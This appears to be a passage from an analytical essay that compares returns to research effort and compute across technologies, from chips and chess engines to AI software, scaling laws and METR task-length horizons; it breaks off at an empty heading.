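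The estimates support the view that rapid improvement is rare and occurs mostly in software, but they are much less reliable for individual technologies. Triulzi and Magee list patent-based estimates beside measured rates for their 30 technologies, and the two can differ widely. Electronic computing improved 33% a year by measurement and 102% by estimate. The estimate for combustion engines was about double the measured rate, while for passenger aircraft it was about half. A figure like 216% should not be given much weight for a technology whose performance nobody has measured.

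### Why computing improves faster

One popular explanation is that computing is young and older technologies have already used up their easy improvements. Koh and Magee (2008), in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, tested this by comparing information and energy technologies over a century or more. They tracked the best available way of doing a job rather than a single device. For example, their record for storing energy runs from the lead-acid batteries of the 1880s to lithium batteries.

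| Job | Information: improvement per year | Energy: improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storing | 21–26% | 3–4% |
| Moving | 19% | 4–13% |
| Transforming (calculating, or converting energy) | 31–37% | 5–6% |

Information technology improved faster throughout the period, including the decades before electronic computers, so Koh and Magee conclude that being newer can't explain its faster improvement. They found a clear slowdown in only one of the 14 measures they studied, the power an engine delivers per dollar, which hardly improved in the last 60 years of the record. But engine makers were also working on fuel efficiency, noise and emissions, which that measure leaves out.

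Miniaturisation is a better explanation. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit in the space of one. Farmer and Lafond note that smaller transistors also run faster, use less power and make computation cheaper. An engine that has to move a lorry gains much less from being small. But miniaturisation does not obviously explain the progress of optical data transmission, which improved faster than chips.

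Another explanation is based on how the parts of a product affect one another. McNerney and colleagues model a product as a set of components, each with its own cost. In their model, an engineer picks a component at random and tries a new version of it, which also changes the costs of the other components it affects. The engineer keeps the change only if the total cost of the affected components falls.

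If each component affects only itself, and new costs are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the chance that a new version is cheaper is proportional to the current cost. Halving the cost therefore makes success half as likely. If a change affects three components, counting the one the engineer picked, all three new costs have to be low together, and halving the cost makes success only an eighth as likely. McNerney and colleagues show that in the long run

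cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

where d is the number of components each change affects and γ is the difficulty of improving a single component (γ = 1 in the examples above). With γd = 3 the learning rate is about 20%, the typical value. The total number of components doesn't affect the exponent.

The formula may also explain the difficulty exponent. If performance is the inverse of cost and attempts are the research input, the model is Jones's law with λ = 1 and β = γd, so progress gets harder faster in products whose parts are more closely connected.

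The model does not easily explain the chip data. Every change affects at least one component, so the ratio can't exceed 1 when γ = 1. The production-based ratio of 0.85 for transistors is within this limit, but the research-based ratio of about 7 is not. Either γ is much lower for chips, or the number of attempts grew much faster than the number of researchers, perhaps because design software let each engineer try more ideas. McNerney and colleagues also acknowledge that engineers use what they know and should do better than random search.

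There are physical reasons to expect fewer interactions between parts in computing. *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement* (Basnet and Magee, 2017) describes the engineer Daniel Whitney's comparison of chips with machines that handle a lot of power. Chips process information at very low power, so designers can electrically isolate the parts and improve them separately. In a power machine, each part has to match the next or energy is lost between them, and high power causes side effects such as heat. Limits on weight and space also push designers to give one part several functions, which makes that part harder to change.

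Basnet and Magee tested the idea on 27 technologies. They read patents to find words that inventors use when one part of a design causes trouble for another, considering candidates such as "prevent" and "undesirable", and then counted six such words in each technology's patents. Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the count was 0.56 (p = 0.002), which accounts for a little under a third of the variation in improvement rates. Word counts are a rough measure, since an inventor may describe a "problem" unrelated to interactions between parts, and patent writing may differ between fields.

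Koh and Magee also could not rule out that computing improved faster because people wanted it more. Stronger demand would have led to more research spending, which none of these datasets include. But chip research grew only about two and a half percentage points a year faster than research across the American economy, so this difference is unlikely to explain most of computing's faster improvement.

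## Software studies: from chess programs to language models

Production records are of little use for software, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Studies of software therefore compare progress with research effort directly. Researchers mostly measure progress as algorithmic efficiency, but they agree less on how to measure effort. They have used the number of tests, authors, papers or employees, as well as spending on computers, and the choice can determine whether a doubling of effort appears to produce more or less than one doubling of output.

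### Chess

Stockfish, the open-source chess program, has the most detailed records. Developers propose changes to its code, and a network of computers called Fishtest plays games between the old and new versions to see which is stronger. Erdil and colleagues used 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. They measured output by converting rating gains into the amount of computing saved, and input by the number of tests Fishtest completed per day, averaged over the previous 30 days.

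Efficiency grew 55% a year and tests grew 23% a year, so the direct ratio is 2.4. Fitting Jones's law to the whole record gave λ = 0.39, β = 0.48 and a returns ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With these exponents, doubling the number of tests speeds up progress by about 31%, but each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28%. Each time efficiency doubles, the project therefore needs 2.3 times as many tests a day to keep the same pace.

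The two ratios differ so much because Stockfish was not in steady growth. According to the fitted exponents, the growth in testing raised the rate of progress by about 9% a year, while rising difficulty lowered it by about 26%. Leaving random jumps aside, progress was slowing by about 17% a year, which made the direct ratio too high.

Unlike the American productivity data, the chess data contain some evidence that the measured input had an effect. Erdil and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that tests made no difference (p = 0.004). They also fitted the law to the first 80% of the record, and a version in which tests matter gave the remaining data about 16 times the probability that a version in which they don't matter did. They call this only a slight advantage, and they chose the 80% cut-off so that the sudden improvement of 2020 would fall in the part used for fitting.

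Each test uses both a developer's idea and computing time, so the number of tests can rise without anyone having more ideas if people connect more computers to Fishtest. The figure of 0.83 therefore measures the returns to labour and computing combined. As a measure of research input, the number of tests is more like the number of experiments an AI laboratory runs than its number of employees.

Based on the standard error, the 95% range is roughly 0.5 to 1.1, so the true ratio could be slightly above 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives this estimate more weight than estimates for other software because the data are better. That seems right for chess, but one program with its own testing system may be a poor guide to software in general.

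### Four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues also estimated the ratio for four fields where they had only an average rate of progress. Computer vision software recognises images. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, and efficiency here means how little practice the program needs. SAT solvers work out whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.

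The input was the number of different people who had published papers in the field, according to the research database OpenAlex. The table's figures for growth in the number of authors follow from the doubling times and the direct ratios.

| Field | Years | Efficiency doubles every | Growth of authors per year | Direct ratio | Bayesian estimate (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 64% | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
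| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 46% | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8% | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 7% | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

All four estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the output estimate for that field is the least reliable. Erdil and colleagues had no measured doubling time for the efficiency of SAT algorithms. Another study had concluded that better algorithms helped at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues assumed that algorithms had doubled in efficiency every two years, the Moore's law rate for hardware.

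The vision estimate is the most important of the four, because later work on AI starts from it. Its weak point is the author count, which is drawn only from papers that cover both computer vision and deep learning (the training of large neural networks). Deep learning was a small field in 2012, so the count started low and grew very fast. Counting everyone who worked on computer vision would probably give slower growth and a higher ratio. But the gains arguably came from the people who switched to deep learning.

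Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an even broader comparison, covering algorithms of all kinds, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The median family of algorithms became 28% more efficient per year on large problems. They estimated that the research workforce grew about 7% a year, since the number of American programmers rose roughly 12-fold between 1970 and 2014 and the number of computer science degrees rose 20- to 25-fold. Efficiency therefore doubled about four times for each doubling of the workforce.

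Eth and Davidson advise particular caution with this figure. Close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved, so the median could have been near zero if a few more had stagnated. Another reason for caution is that most programmers don't design new algorithms.

### Estimates for AI software

No record for AI is as detailed as the one for Stockfish, so Eth and Davidson started from the vision estimate of 1.4 and considered what it leaves out. Training efficiency excludes improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model for a task or giving it tools, and some of the gain from models that can do new things. They thought each omission might raise the ratio by up to a factor of two, and their best guess for it was between 1 and 4.

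They then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the stock of hardware stays fixed. Past researchers had more computing every year, which let them run more and larger experiments, so some of the apparent return to their research may have come from the extra computing.

In a Forethought paper of August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden replaced these rough ranges with a series of explicit adjustments. They define output as the amount of research AI can do on fixed hardware, and input as cumulative research labour.

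| Adjustment | Effect | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to explore | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software comes closer to its limits by 2030 | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

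The adjustment for capability is the largest. Davidson and Houlden count a better model as a doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as running twice as many copies of the old one would. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can use its existing chips to train a better model, which also needs somewhat less computing power to run. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this speeds up research as much as about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies would, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2.

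The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in computer vision. Epoch AI found that efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, holding the level of performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden prefer the slower rate for a world with fixed hardware. When computers keep growing, researchers can find the easy improvements at each new size, but they lose this source of progress when the hardware stays the same.

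The last adjustment assumes that AI software can become about ten billion times more efficient before it reaches its limits, and that the ratio falls evenly to zero along the way. Each tenfold improvement then lowers the ratio by 0.17, so three by 2030 lower it by about 0.5.

The adjustments nearly cancel out, so the result of 1.2 is close to Davidson and Houlden's starting figure of 1.4. But most of the adjustments are judgements, and a single one can determine whether the result is above or below 1. Without the doubling for capability, it would be about 0.6. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 is the median divided and multiplied by three. They spread the probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of it above 1.

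In November 2025, Ho and Whitfill applied the Bayesian method to language models as well as computer vision, with the number of published papers as the input. The median ratios were 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision, both with very wide ranges. The vision figure is a little lower than the earlier 1.4, perhaps because they counted papers instead of authors.

A count of papers on language models also misses research that language models depend on. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, which link the layers of a neural network. These came largely from computer vision and are now common in language models. Adding all vision papers to the count wouldn't solve the problem, because most of them have nothing to do with language. Ho and Whitfill therefore made another estimate from the staff and compute of a single company, OpenAI.

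| Study | Output | Input | Method | Returns ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, March 2025 | AI software, including capability | Researchers | Judgement, starting from vision data | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware |
| Davidson and Houlden, August 2025 | AI software, including capability | Research labour | Five adjustments to the vision estimate | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) |
| Ho and Whitfill, November 2025 | Training efficiency in vision | Papers | Bayesian | 1.26 |
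| Ho and Whitfill, November 2025 | Training efficiency of language models | Papers | Bayesian | 1.89 |
| Ho and Whitfill, November 2025 | Training efficiency of language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | Direct ratio | 0.96 |

These five results are far from independent. Both Forethought estimates start from the vision study by Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill use its method for two of theirs. The last row has the only estimate below 1, which is also the only one that includes compute in the research input.

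### How fast does AI software improve?

An estimate for language models needs a figure for yearly progress, and the published figures differ enormously. Cunningham and colleagues list several. The table divides each by staff growth of 0.85 log points a year (about 2.3-fold), which is Ho and Whitfill's figure for OpenAI since late 2022.

| Source | Fall in compute needed, per year | Log points per year | Returns ratio on staff alone |
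|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), small models | 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025), largest models | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| Whitfill and colleagues (2025) | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Ho (2026) | 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 |

At this rate of staff growth, efficiency has to improve by more than 2.3-fold a year for the ratio to exceed 1. Two reports of the same study's result fall on either side of that threshold. Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach and colleagues' figure for the largest models as 2.5-fold, but Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), reports it as 2.23-fold. The lower figure would make the ratio 0.94.

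The ranges around the individual figures are also wide. Ho gives a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the 2024 estimate of 3-fold, which came from a paper he led. His best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold, and he admits that it might change from day to day. If staff is the only input counted, the ratio is 0.8 at 2-fold and 4.6 at 50-fold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports the highest rates, from 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. It takes the models that reached a given level of performance with less training compute than any earlier model and draws a line through them. These rates would give ratios of 3.3 to 4.8.

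*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, begins with three estimates that agree much more closely. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8 months, which is about a 2.8-fold improvement a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold a year, and the falling prices of open models suggest about 3-fold. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the estimates don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's is about the cost of training a model, while the price-based one is about what customers pay to use one.

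Some of the disagreement comes from sparse data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a benchmark stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. With so few comparable models, one pair can produce an absurd trend. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, every year.

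Fitting a statistical model to all the data avoids such results but depends on the model's assumptions. The 2024 paper assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. With a ninth of 1.10 log points, the ratio with staff as the input would be about 0.14.

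The studies also cover different parts of model development. The 2024 estimate includes only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns mostly from text. Since then, much of the progress has come from post-training, especially teaching models to reason step by step before answering. Ho cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain in efficiency on some science and mathematics tests. Too little public data exists to turn this gain into a yearly rate, but the gain is one reason his guess is higher than the older estimates.

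Ho writes that replacing a 3-fold yearly gain with a 10-fold one should raise existing estimates of the ratio several-fold. If growth was steady, the increase is smaller, because the ratio depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain, and the logarithm of 10 is only 2.1 times the logarithm of 3.

### Better algorithms, better data or bigger computers

Ho doubts that efficiency has improved tenfold a year. At that rate, it would have improved about a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. In Ho's view, the two models don't look different enough for better algorithms to explain such a gain.

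Better data could explain part of it. Developers once trained models on unfiltered web pages, but they now select text carefully and have other models write some of it. A small model can also learn by imitating a large one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the model it copied and needed only 3% of the training compute. Efficiency studies usually count the compute that trained the small model but not the compute that trained the large one, so some of the measured gain comes from uncounted compute.

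This affects both halves of the ratio. Copying a stronger model makes it much cheaper to reach a level that others have already reached, but doesn't necessarily help the leading laboratory go further, so it could inflate measures of how cheaply later models catch up. Data are also an input to research. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion. A ratio that counts only staff as an input attributes to them gains that the laboratory bought elsewhere.

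Gundlach and colleagues propose a different explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*: some improvements help large models much more than small ones. They trained the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM design with varying amounts of compute. To reach the same accuracy, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. The advantage grew by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute.

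Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, close to the largest training runs in the data, gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The many smaller improvements contributed little.

If this is right, efficiency can keep rising for years after a discovery without any further discoveries, because developers keep applying it to larger models. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth would then credit researchers with gains that came from bigger computers. The effect could be large. Gundlach and colleagues' rates of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest give ratios of 0.5 and 1.1 for the same staff growth.

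Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a better algorithm helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. Progress would then stop soon after compute stopped growing, no matter how many researchers were working. They consider it settled that past algorithmic progress was strongest at large scale, but don't claim that real AI development is this extreme.

There is little evidence for the exact size of the effect. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so the result for 10²³ relies on the trend continuing over another factor of 100,000. Their study didn't test improvements in data or post-training. Ho also points out that models improved a lot in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily. He thinks both explanations are partly right, but that even together they may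 not account for all of the measured progress.

A direct comparison gives some support to the middle of the range. The open model gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both used about the same amount of training compute. Ho calculates that this difference amounts to an efficiency gain of 2 to 5 times a year. If staff were the only input counted, the ratio would be between 0.8 and 1.9. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* arrives at 1.07 for 2026, but also identifies the rate of efficiency progress as the input to the calculation for which existing estimates differ most.

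### Staff, compute or both

Laboratories have expanded their computing power even faster than their staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the staff of leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Most of a laboratory's research compute goes into experiments. In 2024, for example, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for the final training runs of released models.

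To combine labour and compute into one input, Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of research spending:

growth of research input = Σ (share of spending × growth of that input)

The rule assumes that a laboratory spends its money sensibly. If another dollar of compute would advance research more than another dollar of salaries, the laboratory should move money into compute until an extra dollar of either is equally useful. An input's share of spending then equals its elasticity, the percentage by which research rises when that input rises by 1%, so an input with two thirds of the budget gets a weight of two thirds. The rule also assumes that doubling every input doubles the research input. λ accounts separately for any losses from duplicated work.

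Ho and Whitfill's estimate for OpenAI is a worked example. They set efficiency growth at 1.1 log points a year, staff growth at 0.85, compute growth at 1.3 and the share of compute at about two thirds. On staff alone, the ratio is

1.1 ÷ 0.85 = 1.3

With both inputs, it is

growth of research input = (2/3 × 1.3) + (1/3 × 0.85) = 1.15

1.1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.96

The technology is the same in both calculations. The ratio falls below 1 only because compute grew faster than staff and made up most of the budget.

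The 0.96 is the return when labour and compute grow together. If labour doubles while compute stays the same, the research input rises by only a third of a doubling, so efficiency rises by about 0.32 doublings. This assumes that extra labour can partly make up for missing compute, and the gain would be smaller if it couldn't.

The share of compute in the budget is uncertain, but it hardly affects the combined ratio. OpenAI's 2024 budget had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, which makes the share 59%. The share rises to about 75% if the estimate counts only research staff, includes their stock compensation and uses a broader definition of research. This increase lowers the combined ratio only from 0.99 to 0.93, but it lowers labour's contribution from 0.40 to 0.23.

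The estimate of compute growth is a weaker part of the calculation, because Ho and Whitfill based it on OpenAI's yearly spending on compute. If each dollar buys more computing every year, compute grew faster than spending. With growth of 1.6 log points instead of 1.3, for example, the combined ratio would be about 0.8.

Cunningham and colleagues explain that one can also calculate growth in research input by subtracting the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. However, no suitable price index exists for AI research. A general index would be misleading because computing gets cheaper quickly while salaries don't.

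The staff figures are also flawed because they count everyone a company employs, not just those who work on making algorithms more efficient. If OpenAI hired sales and support staff faster than researchers after the success of ChatGPT, its research staff grew more slowly than 0.85 log points a year, so the ratio is too low.

Laboratories also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill note that including academic research would lower the growth of the input and raise the ratio. It is unclear how much academic research should count, because methods that work in a small academic experiment may fail in a model thousands of times larger.

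For their own calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency, staff and compute for experiments all triple every year. The ratio is then exactly 1, whatever the shares of spending on staff and compute. This is a rough assumption, since leaving out compute and letting staff grow 2-fold to 3-fold a year gives a ratio anywhere from 1.0 to 1.6.

The newest research input is the compute used to run AI assistants for researchers. No laboratory has published how much of its research spending goes to this compute. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If that pace lasted a year and this use averaged only 2% of research spending, total research input would grow by about 1.26 log points instead of 1.1. With the same progress in efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues' ratio would fall from 1 to 0.87.

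Much of the gap between the Forethought estimates and Ho and Whitfill's also comes from how they treat compute. Davidson and Houlden lower their ratio by a quarter, from 4 to 3, for a world in which compute for experiments stops growing. Ho and Whitfill's figures fall by three quarters, from 1.3 when counting staff alone to 0.3 for the contribution of labour. Applying that larger reduction in Davidson and Houlden's calculation would give a final ratio of about 0.4 instead of 1.2.

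Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller reduction by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so laboratories could never run many more of these experiments than before. If so, past progress did not depend on running more of them. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory with fixed hardware could still run more experiments of a given size every year.

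Faster efficiency gains would raise all of these ratios. At Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, the combined ratio is 2.0 and labour's contribution is 0.67. For labour alone to contribute more than 1, efficiency would have to improve about 32-fold a year, three times Ho's best guess but within the range that MIRI reports.

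## What a doubling of computing power buys: model error, task length and revenue

Most public claims that AI has hit diminishing returns are about compute, not research effort. The claim is that each doubling of the compute used to train a model improves it less than the last. The same arithmetic applies with compute as the input, but the result depends heavily on which output is measured. Each doubling of compute yields about 0.05 doublings when the output is a model's prediction error (counting each halving of error as a doubling of output), and about 1 when it is the length of the tasks the model can complete. For revenue, the figure was about one fifth in the computer industry in the past and is near 1 for one AI company today.

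### Model error

A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) Researchers call its average error the loss. For each word, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss falls along a power law as training compute grows:

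loss = constant × compute^(−κ)

This has the same form as Wright's law, but the exponent κ was only about 0.05. Since 2^(−0.05) is 0.966, doubling the compute cuts the loss by 3.4%. If we measure output as the inverse of the loss, each doubling of compute yields 0.05 doublings of output, a lower ratio than for research on any of the crops.

In a 2025 essay, *The Scaling Paradox*, the philosopher Toby Ord called the returns to computing power extremely poor. At an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Ord attributed the rapid progress of AI to an explosive increase in the resources spent on training.

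The million-fold figure assumes that the loss can keep falling towards zero. It can't, because text is partly unpredictable and even a perfect model would sometimes be surprised. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with a floor, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. The loss above the floor has two parts, one that shrinks as the model gets bigger (exponent 0.34) and one that shrinks as it sees more data (exponent 0.28). When a developer divides compute between the two in the best way, the exponent for compute is

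κ = (0.34 × 0.28) ÷ (0.34 + 0.28) = 0.15

Their own model, Chinchilla, shows how much the floor matters. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94 and puts the floor at 1.69.

| Measure of error | Fall per doubling of compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Whole loss, 2020 law | 3.4% | 1,000,000-fold |
| Loss above the floor, 2022 law | 10% | 90-fold |
| Whole loss, 2022 law, starting from Chinchilla | 1.3% | Impossible |

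The last two rows describe the same model and the same doubling of compute. The avoidable error, which is the total error minus the floor, halves with 90 times the compute, but the total error can never halve.

The loss is also a logarithm, so it has the same problem as Elo ratings in chess. Doubling Chinchilla's compute would raise the typical probability it gives to the right word from 14.4% to 14.8%, but neither formula shows how much more useful the model becomes. Ord is right that the curve is shallow, but it doesn't follow that the returns are poor in any unit that users care about.

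Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, accepts the shallow curve and asks how developers can afford to keep moving along it. Lu interprets the compute in the law as the amount of calculation a model needs, whatever machine performs it. More efficient chips and programs then let a developer do more of this calculation with the same electricity. If a developer uses the same amount of energy every year and efficiency doubles n times a year, the share of the avoidable loss that remains after t years is

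(1 + (2^(nt) − 1) ÷ (0.69 × n))^(−κ)

Lu's example uses an exponent of 0.063. With no efficiency gains, ten years of training would remove 14% of the avoidable loss. If efficiency improved by half a doubling a year, the pace of Moore's law, training would remove 25%. At three quarters of a doubling a year, the pace OpenAI measured for image recognition between 2012 and 2019, it would remove 31%. Some efficiency measures have improved much faster. The price of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, or about four halvings a year, though Lu cautions that this is a different quantity from training efficiency.

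Lu concludes that continued scaling requires repeated efficiency doublings. That follows if budgets stay roughly constant, but laboratories have also increased their budgets every year, and Lu allows that bigger clusters can provide part of the extra compute. The paper has no new measurements, but it makes the useful point that even a shallow power law is compatible with steady progress. If compute grows fivefold a year and κ is 0.05, the loss falls by about 8% every year, though spending also rises unless efficiency does.

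Both scaling laws describe pre-training, but developers now also improve models through post-training and by letting them use more compute while they answer. Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on a formula for either method, so a flattening pre-training curve would not show how much progress these methods could still bring.

### From accuracy to task length

A slightly more accurate model may be able to do much longer tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple case. A task consists of equal steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing n steps is pⁿ, so the length at which the model has even odds is

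H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.75% it is 277. The second improvement in accuracy is half the size of the first, so progress would seem to be dwindling on a chart of accuracy, but each improvement doubles the length of the task.

This is a good argument against reading too much into test scores close to 100%, but it is a weaker answer to Ord. When p is close to 1, H is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the task length still requires halving the error rate. If errors per step fell as slowly as the loss does in the 2020 law, doubling the compute would lengthen tasks by only 3.5%, and doubling the length would take a million times the compute. Compute can have good returns in task length only if errors per step fall far faster than the loss.

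Sinha and colleagues' experiments suggest that they can. The researchers gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so it tests only whether a model can keep following a simple procedure.

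Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns. The gains from size did not appear to diminish, although Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a scaling law. Training a model to reason before answering made a bigger difference than size. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four steps in a single turn, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

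The formula fails when accuracy drops during a task, as it did in the experiments. The success rate of Qwen3-32B, the best performer in the test without reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns, though a constant accuracy of 99% would have delayed this until turn 69. To find out why accuracy dropped, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more the model made at turn 100. Even an error-free record didn't restore its initial accuracy, so the length of the record mattered as well. Larger models were no less affected by their earlier errors, but reasoning models avoided the problem.

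### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task that the model completes on half its attempts. To time the tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

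Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their colleagues at METR introduced the measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, also reported a speed-up, with doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

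Ord suggested in another 2025 essay that a very simple model explains METR's results: an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human working time. This is Sinha and colleagues' formula with minutes in place of steps. One of METR's findings fits it poorly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours and always failed on another third. If each of those tasks had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of them. Most failures therefore seem to come from particular tasks that the AI can't do, and a longer horizon probably reflects new skills as well as fewer slips.

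### The horizon against training compute

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or 2.0 to 2.3 doublings. Dividing the number of times the task-length horizon doubles each year by this figure gives the doublings of task length per doubling of training compute.

| Horizon trend | Horizon doublings per year | Ratio if compute grows 4-fold | Ratio if compute grows 5-fold |
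|---|---|---|---|
| METR, since 2019 (every 7 months) | 1.7 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| METR, since 2023 (every 131 days) | 2.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| WeirdML, since 2023 (every 4.8 months) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The last row comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a separate benchmark of machine-learning tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 38 hours on WeirdML and about 12 hours on METR's tasks. But horizons grow at nearly the same rate on both benchmarks, and the ratio depends on that rate rather than on the level.

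All the ratios are more than fourteen times the 0.05 for model error, though compute is the input in both cases. But training compute was not the only thing that grew. Developers also found better algorithms and data, and the table credits compute with all of their effect. Parker Whitfill and colleagues' 2025 estimate, one of those listed for software progress, is that the compute needed for a given performance falls 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings. If physical compute grows fourfold, effective compute then doubles 3.8 times a year, with slightly more than half of the growth from hardware and spending and the rest from software. The ratio since 2023 drops from 1.4 to

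2.8 ÷ 3.8 = 0.73

At fivefold growth, the figure is 0.67. If software and hardware are interchangeable, a laboratory that doubled the compute of its next training run and changed nothing else could therefore expect the horizon to rise by about 0.7 doublings, to 1.6 to 1.7 times its previous length.

This is the right ratio for a single training run, but perhaps not for the industry over a decade. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker argue that software progress depends on compute, because researchers need it for experiments. A slowdown in compute would then slow software progress too. Under their assumptions, the horizon grows in proportion to compute, so the undivided ratios in the table would be the better guide. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they forecast that AI models would reach a one-month horizon at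 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Their model assumes that software alone can't drive progress, so the forecast can't be evidence for that claim.

Individual models follow the trend only loosely. Greenblatt pointed out in August 2025 that several laboratories had completed training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning without producing a very large jump in the horizon. A ratio from industry-wide trends is a poor guide to what one unusually large training run will achieve.

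### How far to trust the horizon

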